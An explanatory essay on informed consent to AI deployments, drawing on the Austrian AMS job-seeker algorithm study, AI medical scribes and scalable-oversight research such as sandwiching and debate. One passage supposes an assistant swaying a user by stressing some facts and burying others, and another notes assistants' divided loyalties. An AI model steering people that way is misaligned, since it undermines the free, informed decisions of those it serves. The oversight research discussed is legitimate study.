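# Can AI assistants help non-experts give meaningful consent to AI deployments?

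## What meaningful consent requires and what an AI assistant could add

Consent to an AI deployment is meaningful when a capable person understands what matters about the system and agrees to it, but could have refused. Deployment means using an AI system on or around real people, such as software that scores job-seekers or records a visit to the doctor. Very few of the people affected can check how well such software works. A separate AI assistant could help by explaining the system, answering questions about it or arguing over its merits, so that a layperson can judge it well enough to give or refuse meaningful consent.

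An employer in Chicago might ask a woman applying for an office job to record a video interview for an AI program to analyse. The Illinois General Assembly's *Disclosure of the use of artificial intelligence analysis*, a section of state law in force since January 2020, requires the employer to tell her beforehand that AI will be used, explain how it works and what general types of characteristics it uses, and get her consent. If the employer complies, she might read that the program considers her choice of words and tone of voice, and agree because she wants the job. She still wouldn't know how often it rejects people who would have done the job well, or whether it does worse with accents like hers. Even if the notice gave an error rate, she would have nothing to compare it with.

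The employer here is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use and may ask people to consent to it. The applicant is an affected person, a term that also covers people who never use a system but whom it makes decisions about or records.

### The conditions of valid consent

The standards for judging her consent come from medicine and research on human subjects, where they developed in response to abuse. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 required voluntary consent in response to Nazi physicians' experiments on concentration camp prisoners. In the United States, the investigators of the Tuskegee syphilis study kept disadvantaged black men from effective treatment so they could keep observing the disease. A US national commission completed the Belmont Report in 1979. The report, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) hosts online as *Read the Belmont Report*, cites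 both cases and divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Bioethicists commonly add that the person must have the capacity to decide and must actually give consent. *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (Dougherty, 2020) lists all five conditions.

People asked to consent to AI deployments seldom lack the capacity to decide. The law in many Western jurisdictions presumes that adults can make their own medical decisions, as Hawkins and Charland (2008) note in *Decision-Making Capacity*. The applicant in Chicago can weigh a decision as well as anyone, but she lacks the information she needs to weigh this one.

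Disclosure is meant to give people the information they need to consent. Research codes generally call for disclosing the procedure, its purpose, its risks and benefits, any alternative treatments, and the chance to ask questions and withdraw. It is less clear how much detail is enough. Nir Eyal (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, distinguishes three legal standards: what professionals customarily mention, what a reasonable person would want to know, and what this particular person would want to know given her own idea of a good life. A printed notice can follow custom or guess what a reasonable person would want to know, but it cannot find out what the particular person reading it cares about. A conversational assistant could ask her, which is one reason to think it might add something.

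Comprehension is harder to secure. It requires that a person can correctly answer questions about the system or apply what they know about it, which is different from feeling informed. The Belmont Report makes investigators responsible for checking comprehension, a duty that grows with the risk, and suggests that oral or written tests are sometimes appropriate. Yet Dougherty observes that patients and research participants regularly fail to understand basic facts they have just been told. Eyal describes one persistent pattern, the therapeutic misconception, in which people in a trial overestimate the benefits to themselves, partly because they don't realize that the trial's purpose is to produce knowledge.

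*Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) points out that even developers often cannot explain why an advanced model produced a given output. Some of what the applicant might want to know is therefore unknown to anyone, and an ordinary reader may not understand the rest. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), on AI agents that diagnose patients in sub-Saharan Africa, treats the right to know about such a system, to refuse it or to ask for human review as an extension of existing consent rules. It also warns against assuming that any patient population understands AI.

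Philosophers disagree about whether poor comprehension invalidates consent. Some hold that a person authorises an act only if she understands its nature, purpose, risks, benefits and alternatives, wherever she learned about them. Others require both that the party seeking consent disclose this information and that she understand it. On a more lenient view, that party need only take reasonable steps to disclose it, and she need only roughly understand what she is agreeing to. If the lenient view is right, a decent notice may already be enough, and an AI assistant would be helpful but not necessary. If understanding is necessary, much of the consent people give to AI systems is probably invalid, and a tool that improved comprehension could make some of it valid. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), on social robots, takes the stricter view and treats the ability to absorb the information as a precondition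 of informed consent. Dougherty partly agrees, arguing that consent fails when it results from the person not being in a good enough position to give it, even if the other party has done all it could to help.

Consent is voluntary only if it is free of coercion and undue influence. The Belmont Report describes coercion as a threat and undue influence as an excessive or improper offer. It concedes that nobody can state precisely where justifiable persuasion ends and undue influence begins, which matters a good deal for an assistant that works by making arguments.

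A real option to refuse is a separate requirement, because a person may face no threat or bribe and still have nowhere else to go. Eyal discusses a poor patient who can get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky trial. The lack of a decent alternative can't by itself explain why his consent seems involuntary, because a rich patient who must choose between an unpleasant drug and death also lacks one, and nobody thinks her consent is invalid. One reply is that consent fails only when the offer itself unfairly takes options away. The video interview looks worse by that test if the employer used to read every application by hand and now considers only people who accept the software.

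The Illinois section bars an employer from using AI to evaluate applicants who have not consented, but it doesn't guarantee them another way to be considered for the job. The EU AI Act's *Article 61* goes further. People can refuse or withdraw at any time, without detriment and without giving reasons, and they must be told how to request the reversal of an AI system's predictions or decisions. But the article covers only tests in real-world conditions outside the act's regulatory "sandboxes", where the European Commission's *Recital 141* includes consent among the guarantees for testing high-risk systems. Other rules govern the systems' ordinary use afterwards. The whole act, amended in 2026, will take full effect only in 2028, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

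No explanation, however good, supplies a missing exit. An assistant can tell the applicant that she may refuse. It cannot make refusing affordable.

### One person's consent and a group's vote

Some decisions leave no room for individual refusal. A change in traffic rules can affect accident rates on a large scale, but hardly anyone thinks it needs each citizen's consent. An individual's consent gives permission over their own body, data or affairs, and in medicine they can usually withdraw it. A vote authorises a policy for everybody, including those who voted against it, and voters cannot retract their ballots once cast.

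Political philosophers have long tried to treat authorisation and consent as the same thing. In *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, Singh (2022) recounts Hanna Pitkin's objection to John Locke. Locke held that a government's authority over a person requires that person's consent, but he counted merely living in the territory as consent, so people who never agreed to anything are governed exactly like those who did. Pitkin thought this made the notion of consent empty, and that legitimacy must rest on the moral quality of the government. A deployer who tells residents that they "consented" to a system because the council voted for it is reasoning as Locke did. The vote may well justify the deployment by authorising it, but that is different from the residents consenting.

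Group decisions sometimes protect people better than individual consent. Eyal gives the example of research on anonymised health records, where the main risk is a breach of data security. This risk is serious, but few patients could assess it reliably, so asking each of them for a signature does little to protect anyone. Eyal instead proposes legal and technical safeguards, plus a democratic decision on any remaining risk. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) encounter the same problem of scale in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, which draws on interviews with 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers. They describe being informed, consenting and having agency (a hand in shaping the outcome) as successive steps, each depending on the one before. They doubt that consent procedures from small research projects will work for everyone whose data or work an AI system affects.

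An assistant could help in either setting. A voter, though, has to judge the system on behalf of other people as well as herself.

### Questions with right answers and questions without

Informed consent gives one non-expert a veto over any number of experts, whereas Plato thought a sick man should do as his physician says. The veto makes sense because medical decisions can depend on values as well as facts. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion may accept every medical fact the surgeon cites but disagree about what matters more than health, and the surgeon has no special knowledge of that.

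Decisions about AI divide in the same way. Some questions are factual, such as how often the interview software rejects good candidates and how long the employer keeps the video. These have right answers, even if nobody has worked them out. But it is up to the applicant to decide whether a faster reply is worth a one-in-ten chance of a wrong rejection, and no expert can show that her answer is wrong.

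This suggests that the assistant should make her beliefs about the facts more accurate and leave the weighing to her. In practice, these roles are hard to separate, because the assistant has to choose which facts to raise based on a guess about what she values. If it dwells on speed and mentions the error rate last, it can sway her without telling her anything false. Physicians can do something similar when they put the hopeful news at both the beginning and the end of a prognosis, and Eyal leaves open how much mild manipulation of this kind invalidates consent.

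Medical ethics generally accepts consent even when nobody knows some of the relevant facts. For example, people can validly consent to an early trial whose side effects are still unknown. Some philosophers go further and accept consent from people who understand little, provided they know how little they understand. On this view, an assistant would help the applicant by making her recognize how much she doesn't know.

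### What an assistant can do, and the parallel with AI oversight

The most basic help an assistant can give is to simplify. Consent forms that list every serious risk can grow too long to take in, and an assistant can cut ten pages to one, but it then chooses which risks to leave out. An assistant can also answer questions, which helps an applicant who knows what worries her much more than one who has no idea what to ask. A third kind of help is arguing for an answer. In an experimental set-up called consultancy, one AI model argues for an answer researchers have assigned it, whether or not that answer is right. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and a judge, who is either a person or a weaker model, decides which is right.

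Both set-ups come from work on scalable oversight, which seeks methods that let people supervise AI systems on questions they could not judge unaided. Researchers in this field mostly aim to help AI developers, who need reliable feedback on a model's work even when the model knows more than they do. Experiments on future systems that surpass every human are hard to run, so *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) uses a substitute called sandwiching, based on a proposal by Ajeya Cotra. The researchers choose a task at which the model is more capable than the non-expert participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help. The researchers then use experts or an answer key to check how well the participants did.

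In their own trial of the idea, the researchers had participants chat freely with an unreliable assistant about specialist exam questions, and about short stories of some 5,000 words for which they had five minutes. Participants with the assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The results come from eight people, after the researchers excluded one participant per task who had outscored the model without help.

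Later evidence is less encouraging. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed those data and found that people were less likely to answer the exam questions correctly when they talked to the model for more than one turn. Participants may have scored well by answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model, which takes no skill at catching its mistakes. The team then gave 192 people hard questions on which a 2023 version of GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Half of them read the model's arguments for both possible answers before chatting with it. This helped when the model was wrong but brought no overall advantage. In a second experiment, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were false. This finding is troubling for consent, because people who have researched a deployment and feel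 surer about it are the ones whose consent a deployer would like to rely on.

The models in these experiments are far weaker than those of 2026. A stronger model should explain better, but a layperson's own knowledge is less useful for catching its mistakes, and Recchia and colleagues think such knowledge accounted for part of the earlier success. The basic problem also remains, since *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still starts from a user who cannot fully specify what she wants or reliably verify what the model delivers.

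The job applicant with an assistant is in much the same position as a judge in an oversight experiment, except that no expert will ever check her answer. She also has to do more than the judge, because once she has the facts right, she must decide whether they are acceptable to her.

Her AI assistant may also have divided loyalties. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) argues that assistants face competing claims from users, developers and society, and that the fluency and personalisation that make them useful also expose people to inappropriate influence. A lawyer has a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally in the client's interest, but people shouldn't assume that a chatbot on the employer's website has one.

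### Whether a yes responds to the facts

Comprehension tests measure what people know, but not whether that knowledge affects their decisions. Dougherty illustrates why this matters with the case of a physician who fails to tell a patient that removing his prostate will make him sterile. The patient signs, although he is unwilling to become sterile and would have refused the operation had he known. Because the physician's silence explains the signature, the physician cannot use the signature to justify the operation. If the patient had not cared about sterility, the silence would still have been negligent, but it would not have undermined his consent in this way.

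Responsiveness is the degree to which a person's yes or no would change if the facts about the system were different. A simple measure for it is a ratio:

$$R = \frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{acceptable system})}{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{unacceptable system})}$$

"Acceptable" here means acceptable by the person's own standards if she knew the facts. Using the measure therefore does not require a view on which risks are worth taking.

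Suppose 97% of applicants agree when the software is acceptable to them and 97% agree when it is not. Then R is 1, and a yes carries no information about the software. If the figures were 90% and 60%, R would be 1.5, and if they were 90% and 30%, it would be 3. Statisticians call R a likelihood ratio, and it determines how much a yes should change an observer's estimate of the chance that the software is acceptable to a given applicant. If that estimate starts at 50%, a yes should leave it at 50% when R is 1, raise it to 60% when R is 1.5, and raise it to 75% when R is 3.

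A high acceptance rate alone is little evidence of meaningful consent. A deployer who reports that 97% of applicants agreed, without knowing whether the software is acceptable, can't tell whether that is the rate for acceptable software or for unacceptable software. Measuring both rates requires showing comparable groups a sound version of the system and a faulty one, then comparing their answers.

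The ratio needs careful reading. Rates of 3% and 1% also give an R of 3, though people who answered like that would be turning away nearly every system they had reason to want, so the two rates should always appear beside it. A low R, meanwhile, has more than one possible cause. People who cannot afford to refuse will say yes to good and bad systems alike, however well they understand them, and so will people whose helper has talked them all into it. Anyone assessing a case of assisted consent therefore has to ask four things, and no known study answers all of them for a single AI deployment:

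1. Did people understand the system, judging by what they could correctly answer or apply?
2. Did their answer respond to the facts about it?
3. Could they refuse?
4. Whom did the helper serve?

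## Laypeople deciding whether to deploy a job-seeker scoring system in Austria

Researchers in Vienna asked laypeople to spend 40 minutes studying a scoring system before deciding whether it should be deployed, a chance the job applicant in Chicago never had. The system was a real one that Austria's Public Employment Service (AMS) developed to score unemployed people but never put into live use.

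### The AMS algorithm

The AMS algorithm estimated how likely a job-seeker was to find work, so that counsellors could decide what support to offer. *Better Together?* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) lists its aims as more efficient consultations, more effective support and less arbitrary decisions. The algorithm used sex, age group, citizenship, education, health impairments, type of occupation, the regional job market and several facts about past employment. It also used care obligations, but only for women. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), notes in its judgment that the algorithm did not consider motivation, addiction, debt or housing.

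Job-seekers with more than a 66% chance of three months' work within seven months would have gone into a "high" group. Those with less than a 25% chance of six months' work within two years would have gone into a "low" group, and everyone else into a "medium" group. The high group would have received less help because they would probably find work anyway. The low group would have gone to a separate facility, according to *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2023). In theory, this meant more support for people already disadvantaged in the job market. But AMS planned to give the medium group the most support, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, so a low score could also have meant losing a place on an expensive training course.

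Counsellors could overrule a score if they gave a reason, though critics warned that they might hesitate to do so. AMS planned to make counsellors use the system from 1 January 2021. In August 2020, the Austrian data protection authority banned the system from that date unless AMS had a suitable legal basis by then.

### How a score arises

The model was a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum of a person's attributes into a probability. If z is the sum, the probability is

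$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The weights come from the records of past job-seekers. The ones below are invented to keep the sum short. Suppose everyone starts at 0.6, and the model subtracts 0.7 for being over 50, adds 0.3 for an apprenticeship, subtracts 0.6 for a health impairment and subtracts 0.8 for having worked less than three-quarters of the past four years. For a man with all four attributes,

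$$z = 0.6 - 0.7 + 0.3 - 0.6 - 0.8 = -1.2, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{1.2}} \approx 0.23$$

If this is his chance of six months' work within two years, he is in the low group. Without the health impairment, z would be −0.6 and his chance would be 35%, putting him in the medium group. The same impairment would lower the chance by less for someone with better prospects, from 88% to 80%.

A voter could follow all of this and still have little idea whether to support the system. They could understand the sum without realizing that the weights carry forward any discrimination that shaped the old records, or that somebody chose the 25% cut-off. A lay explanation also has to cover what happens to people in each group, how often the predictions are wrong, and what a person can do about a wrong one.

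### The study

Schmude and colleagues recruited 43 adults without technical knowledge of machine learning. Twelve took part alone and 31 in eight focus groups of three to five. Some were job counsellors or trainers, some were current or former job-seekers, and others had no direct stake. All first read a mock newspaper article that gave employers' and unions' views of the system. They then rated their understanding, voted on whether to introduce the system, and rated their confidence in that vote.

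The explanations came next, on 36 printed sheets that each answered one question. Nine sheets covered each of four categories: the data, the details of the system (such as the weights), its use by counsellors, and the context, including who wanted the system and why. Participants received the most basic sheets and could request more detailed ones. At the end they voted and rated themselves again, and the focus groups also made a joint decision.

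In between, they worked on the case of Harald G., a fictional 49-year-old waiter with a bad knee who had spent time caring for his mother. They had to answer four questions:

1. Could he change the data stored about him? (Yes.)
2. Which group would the system put him in? (Low.)
3. What support would he get? (Stabilising measures and closer supervision, rather than training.)
4. Could he appeal? (No.)

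The study did not include an AI assistant, and nobody simplified the sheets on request or argued for a side. Its results therefore show what prepared explanations achieve without an assistant.

### What people understood

Based on the individual scores published by Schmude and colleagues, people working alone answered an average of 3.2 of the four questions correctly, and people in groups 2.2. Guessing would yield about 1.7, since two questions had two possible answers and two had three. The eight members of the two groups that represented people the system would score averaged 1.5, slightly below chance. The sample is small, and the researchers warn against generalising from their numbers, but the result is discouraging for anyone hoping that a well-made information pack will be enough.

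The researchers think people did better alone because they could concentrate. Many of them calculated Harald's exact score, which no group did. Having more time and more education probably helped too. People working alone had 20 minutes for the questions rather than 15, and 11 of the 12 had been to university, compared with about half of the group members. Among university graduates, people working alone averaged 3.2 and group members 2.9. But in one group, made up of colleagues from job training, all five members answered every question correctly. They had found the relevant sheets together and made an educated guess at Harald's score.

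Some of the trouble came from the sheets. One job-seeker compared them to letters from a court: "I understand every single word, but I don't understand the context." The basic sheets showed the weights as rough pluses and minuses, and readers had to request a more detailed sheet to see the actual numbers. The simpler version made the system easier to grasp at first, but one group trying to work out Harald's score couldn't see why the two versions differed. An AI assistant that simplifies will face the same problem, although a reader could ask it about the discrepancy.

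People's ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide to what they knew. After the explanations, 20 of the 43 gave the same rating as before, 12 a higher one and 11 a lower one. One job-seeker went from the lowest rating to the second highest but got only two of the four questions right, while a retired graduate lowered their rating and got all four right. Schmude and colleagues think people rate their understanding against the information they know to exist, so seeing 36 sheets can make them feel they understand less even as they learn more. If so, people might be most likely to say they feel well informed when a deployer has told them very little.

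### Changed minds

Confidence rose for 20 people and fell for eight. Thirteen people changed their votes, seven to no and six to yes, so support for the system only fell from 14 votes to 13. Seven of the eight groups decided against it.

Some participants clearly changed their votes in response to facts about the system. In one group, a social counsellor who had voted yes discovered that care obligations counted against women but not men. "I was really shocked at what was in there," the counsellor told the others, and all three people in the group who had voted yes switched to no. Another participant switched to no after reading more sheets than almost anyone else, but became less confident because it was still unclear how hard it would be for counsellors to disagree with a score.

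Other changes of position had less to do with the system. The only group to accept it was made up of four retired volunteers, three of whom had first opposed it. They paid little attention to the sheets on the weights, and one remarked that the system would no longer affect them. Another member said yes while leaning towards no. A group of five job-seekers jointly rejected the system, but three of them then voted for it in private.

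Groups did give people a chance to argue. When one member found something odd, the others had to defend the system or change their minds. One group noticed that the system gave a woman with a degree who was looking for IT work a 30% chance, and a man with only compulsory schooling who worked as a cleaner 52%. Another group spent its time debating whether any facts about a person are as fixed as the model requires, and never reached a consensus. Several people who worked alone said they missed this kind of exchange. It is less clear whether groups found more arguments overall, because Schmude and colleagues did not count them. Their list of the kinds of argument people made has 17 entries for individuals and 12 for groups.

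The study can't measure responsiveness because everyone judged the same system, and nobody saw a version with, say, fairer weights and a right of appeal. Thirteen votes did change, but only some of the reasons people gave were about the system.

### What affected people want to know

An earlier study by the same team, *Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024), gave 24 people 30 minutes to question a researcher before voting on a system. Half of them judged the AMS algorithm and half judged a wristband that monitors older people and raises an alarm when they fall. Letting people ask questions is closer to what a conversational assistant would do, although here a human answered and tried not to reveal any opinion.

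People asked about the AMS algorithm's inputs 28 times. They also asked why the agency wanted it, how it would be introduced, and how it would affect the relationship between counsellor and job-seeker. One counsellor said that some people open up only after several conversations, and asked whether that would still be possible. People asked mostly practical questions about the wristband, such as whether they could shower with it on.

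Halfway through, the researcher handed out a list of questions that AI practitioners had helped to compile. Many of the technical questions came up only then, and nobody in either half of the study had asked how reliable the predictions were until they saw the list. Several people said afterwards that they hadn't understood everything important but couldn't say what was missing. An assistant would therefore need to raise matters these people hadn't thought of, as well as answer their questions. One participant tried to simplify the decision by asking whether the researcher would have voted yes.

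As in the later study, more people became more confident (nine) than felt they understood more (four). Six felt they understood less. Five people voted for the AMS algorithm, six voted against it, and one declined to vote. Eleven of the 12 people who judged the wristband voted for it.

A more modest improvement is to shorten the document. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) condensed a report on an AI system's risks and benefits into a card with short phrases, tables and contact details for complaints. The card was tested on 235 people, including 105 members of the public who roughly matched the US population by age, sex and race. There were two systems, a supermarket checkout that recognises faces and a car park camera that reads number plates, and each participant used the card for one and a full report for the other. Members of the public then wrote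 to the deployer to thank it or ask it to remove the system, and gave their reasons.

With the card, participants' emails scored 2.9 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.9 with the report, and took about a minute less. Seventy per cent preferred the card. Two of the researchers scored the emails without knowing which document each writer had used. They rewarded clear recommendations and specific arguments, which require people to apply what they have read. But a well-argued email in favour of a bad system could earn full marks, so although the experiment shows that cards help people give reasons, it doesn't show whether they help people reach the right answer. Some participants worried that the card was too simple and might leave something out.

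### An explanation afterwards or a refusal beforehand

AMS did not need job-seekers to consent. Section 25 of the law that governs AMS (reproduced in JUSLINE's *§ 25 AMSG Datenverarbeitung*) authorises it to process personal data essential to its statutory tasks. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent is one of several grounds for using someone's data, and a public body can often rely on a statute instead. The court case that followed was about whether this statute was specific enough and whether the scoring was automated decision-making.

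Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. Explicit consent is one of the exceptions. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025) use the AMS case to examine how the article applies to public administration. The data protection authority argued that AMS's internal guidelines could not rule out decisions based on the score alone. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that, after two earlier rulings, the Federal Administrative Court decided for AMS on 1 September 2025 because counsellors kept full authority to override the score. By then AMS had long since deleted the system and its data, and AMS head Johannes Kopf told reporters that the agency would not revive the project.

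Article 15 lets people ask for meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision and its likely consequences. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had actually used her data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the credit agency claimed trade secrets, it had to show them to the authority or court, which would weigh them against her rights. For the man in the invented example, such an explanation could be that he would have been in the medium group without the health impairment.

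The job-seeker might not be entitled to an explanation, though. In another Austrian dispute over automated credit checks, documented on gesetzefinden.at, a lower court took the view that this part of Article 15 applies only where Article 22 does. If that is right, the job-seeker has no right to have the score explained because the counsellor can override it, a power many voters would count in the system's favour.

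Article 86 of the EU AI Act partly fills this gap. When a deployer bases a significant decision about a person on a high-risk system's output, that person is entitled to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a human makes the final decision. Under the act's original timetable, the article applied from 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendment postponed the main rules for high-risk systems in areas such as employment and public services to December 2027. Since Article 86 depends on a system counting as high-risk, it may be of little use before then. It is also debatable whether a plain logistic regression counts as AI under the act. Kopf has contrasted the regression calculations of that time with the AI his agency would probably use today.

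If all of these rights had applied to Harald and AMS had explained his score perfectly, he could have corrected mistakes in his data and told his counsellor that he disagreed, which the counsellor would have had to record. But he would have learned all this after the system had scored him, and nothing in the planned procedure let him ask for the same support without a score.

The best argument for treating a later explanation as a chance to refuse is that unemployed people deal with the agency repeatedly, so an explanation of one score arrives before the next. That only helps if they can then opt out. The closest the GDPR comes to an opt-out is Article 21, which lets people object, for reasons to do with their own situation, to processing that a public body carries out in the public interest. The body must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. An objection is weaker than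 a refusal because the person has to give reasons and the agency may still override the objection. For Harald's answer to count as consent, AMS would have had to ask him before scoring him and offer an unscored route to the same training courses.

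## Patients asked to accept AI that records their medical visits

Doctors who want to use an ambient AI scribe, which is software that records a visit and drafts the medical note, usually ask the patient first. This leaves patients better off, at least formally, than Austria's job-seekers, whom nobody planned to ask whether an algorithm could score them. But the request tends to come in the exam room, just before the recording starts, and from the person whose help the patient needs.

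### From the conversation to the medical record

In NPR's *I'm a human doctor with human intelligence* (2026), Mara Gordon, a family physician in New Jersey, explains how her AI scribe works. If the patient agrees, she starts an app on her phone and puts the phone on the desk. The app uploads the audio to a cloud service, and speech recognition software works out who is speaking and produces a transcript. A large language model then turns the transcript into a draft note in the standard format for that type of visit. The doctor should check and correct the draft before it enters the patient's record.

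AI scribes sometimes mistake "I do" for "I do not", which could turn a patient's report of chest pain into a denial. Even an accurate transcript can produce a wrong note. One of Gordon's patients had metastatic cancer but didn't believe it, and the draft recorded a misdiagnosis, which Gordon caught. Eileen Kim, a physician at the University of California San Diego, told Gordon that overburdened doctors don't have time to review every draft properly, and that other AI tools then read the uncorrected notes and spread the errors.

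Providers handle patient data differently, so a patient who has agreed to one AI scribe knows little about how another provider's scribe data will be handled. Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, told reporters that it stores recordings for no more than 14 days, according to The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026). Interior Health, a Canadian health authority, promises in its *Patient handout for AI scribe* to delete temporary transcripts once the doctor saves the final note. But *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025) quotes a New York physician who was uncomfortable because a product team had said that storage would last up to a year and that the transcripts would help improve the technology.

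Patients may also be unable to check a note against the recording. The American Medical Association's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports that a Washington judge ruled that patients have no right to the audio, which the judge likened to handwritten notes.

### Brief and detailed requests

Lawrence and colleagues studied consent to AI scribes at NYU Langone Health, a large academic medical centre in New York. They observed and interviewed 18 clinicians at work, and surveyed 103 patients who had already encountered a scribe at a visit.

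When patients received basic information about the technology, 84 (82%) consented. When the request also covered the AI features, data storage and corporate involvement, 57 (55%) did. They answered in an online survey, where refusing had no consequences for them. More than four in five had a college degree, and nobody tested what they had understood.

At least 96% of the patients rated it important to know how the audio was used, where it went and who had access to it. About 78% wanted to know whether discussing illegal activity in a recorded visit carried legal risks. Many of the clinicians couldn't have answered, because they were unsure themselves how the data was stored or secured.

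Refusal is much rarer in practice. Lawrence and colleagues cite an evaluation covering 2.5 million uses at Kaiser Permanente in California, where fewer than 0.5% of patients refused after a sign or a spoken explanation. Suppose that just one patient in ten would find the scribe unacceptable if they knew the facts. Even if every refusal came from this group, 95% of them still went along with it, so the ratio R from the first section could be no higher than

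$$R = \frac{1.00}{0.95} \approx 1.05$$

An acceptance rate this high is almost no evidence that patients find the scribe acceptable. One NYU physician explained such rates by asking, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" Some clinicians also didn't use the scribe with patients they had a "gut feeling" would dislike it, which keeps likely refusals out of the count.

Later surveys found more reluctance than Kaiser's figure suggests. *Patient perspectives on clinicians' use of ambient AI scribes* (Shah, Murtagh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,202 Stanford patients after visits with a scribe. About 74% wanted their clinician to use it again and 19% did not. All the patients could have declined it the first time. Some of the 19% may have changed their minds after the visit, but others probably had doubts and kept quiet. The survey didn't ask about privacy or trust.

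People who had not yet experienced an AI scribe were less enthusiastic. *Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology* (Leiserowitz, Mansfield and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,893 patients at the University of California, Davis, before the technology was introduced there. 48% expected a positive effect on their visits, 33% were neutral and 19% expected a negative one. The survey's description of the tool covered note-taking and the physician's review, but not data storage or the vendor. When patients wrote about their concerns, 39% of the comments were about accuracy and only 15% about privacy. People may worry mostly about the parts of a system they have been told about.

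*Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations* (Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller, 2026) found that only six of 55 patients at an English fracture clinic thought they understood ambient AI very well. Of the 54 who answered the questions on consent, 26 were likely to opt in, 24 wanted to give consent every time, and 12 preferred that the clinic not use AI at all. Patients who had heard of ambient AI were no more or less willing to opt in, but a sample this small could reveal only a large difference.

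Patients seem to object less to AI scribes than to other medical AI. In *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Foresman, Biro and colleagues, 2025), 17 patients and family members in a focus group rated their comfort with a scribe at an average of 4.2 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for a virtual human that delivers a diagnosis. But participants wanted to hear about the scribe before the visit, and one asked to review the note before it entered the record.

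### Better judgement or greater alarm

The drop from 82% to 55% at NYU could mean that patients judged the scribe more accurately once they knew more about it. It could also mean that talk of data storage and corporations would have put them off no matter how well the hospital protected their data.

There is some evidence for better judgement in the survey itself. Sixty-one of the 103 patients did not want the scribe's vendor to have their data, and 84 agreed to the brief request. These groups must overlap by at least

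$$84 + 61 - 103 = 42$$

So at least 42 people agreed to the scribe even though they objected to something that cloud-based scribes normally involve. This resembles Dougherty's example of the patient who signs because his physician hasn't mentioned sterility. With the detailed request, the minimum falls to 15, though we can't tell from the published totals how far the actual number fell. Some patients may also have taken "sharing" to mean selling or reusing the data, which they could oppose while accepting that the vendor processes it.

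Asking for consent may also alarm patients. One clinician reported that asking for permission "in itself causes suspicion". Both percentages cover all 103 patients, so those who saw a second, longer request may have taken it as a sign that something was wrong.

A better experiment would vary the scribe as well as the explanation. One version could delete recordings after 14 days, and another could keep them for a year and let the vendor study them. Assume for simplicity that patients who know the facts accept the first and reject the second. If a detailed request lowered agreement to 55% for both, R would be 1 and the details would only have frightened people. If agreement were 80% for the first and 30% for the second, R would be about 2.7. The average would still be 55%, so the NYU result fits either pattern.

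A hospital needs a patient's valid permission to record a visit, and an uninformed yes doesn't provide it. Patients don't need a good reason to refuse, so a refusal made out of fear is still valid. Fear may still lead patients to refuse something they would have valued. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (2026), 27 of 39 patients agreed that their physician focused on them more with the scribe on.

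### Consent documents in AI trials

Clinical trials give people more to read than a doctor's spoken question does. Su, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials*, examined the consent documents of 114 trials involving AI on the registry ClinicalTrials.gov. They checked whether each was under 15,000 characters, or about ten minutes' reading, and scored below 13 on the SMOG readability index. The index estimates the years of schooling a reader needs:

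$$\text{SMOG} = 3.13 + 1.043\sqrt{30 \times \frac{\text{words of three or more syllables}}{\text{sentences}}}$$

A score of 13 corresponds to about three long words per sentence. Only 16 documents (14%) met both criteria. Most documents were short enough but too difficult to read, and documents for riskier trials were no easier.

The omissions are more serious. Sixty-six forms (58%) did not disclose the type of AI or its use, compared with 34 of the registry entries. So in at least 32 trials, researchers described their AI in a public registry but not in the form they gave participants. Twenty-one forms mentioned no risks. Every form included a right to withdraw, but 51 did not say what would happen to the person's data afterwards, and only four gave participants a choice.

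A chatbot could put most of these forms into plainer words, but it couldn't explain what the AI does if the researchers had never written that down. The registry versions may differ from the forms participants received, and staff may have told participants some of what the forms left out.

Su and colleagues propose a checklist of minimum requirements. Forms should state the AI's type, role and autonomy, explain any departure from standard care, and present risks as prominently as benefits. They should also say who can access the data, how long it is kept and what happens to it after withdrawal. The limits on length and difficulty would remain, with a stricter SMOG limit of 10 for high-risk trials. Researchers would also have to tell participants when an AI system changes during the trial.

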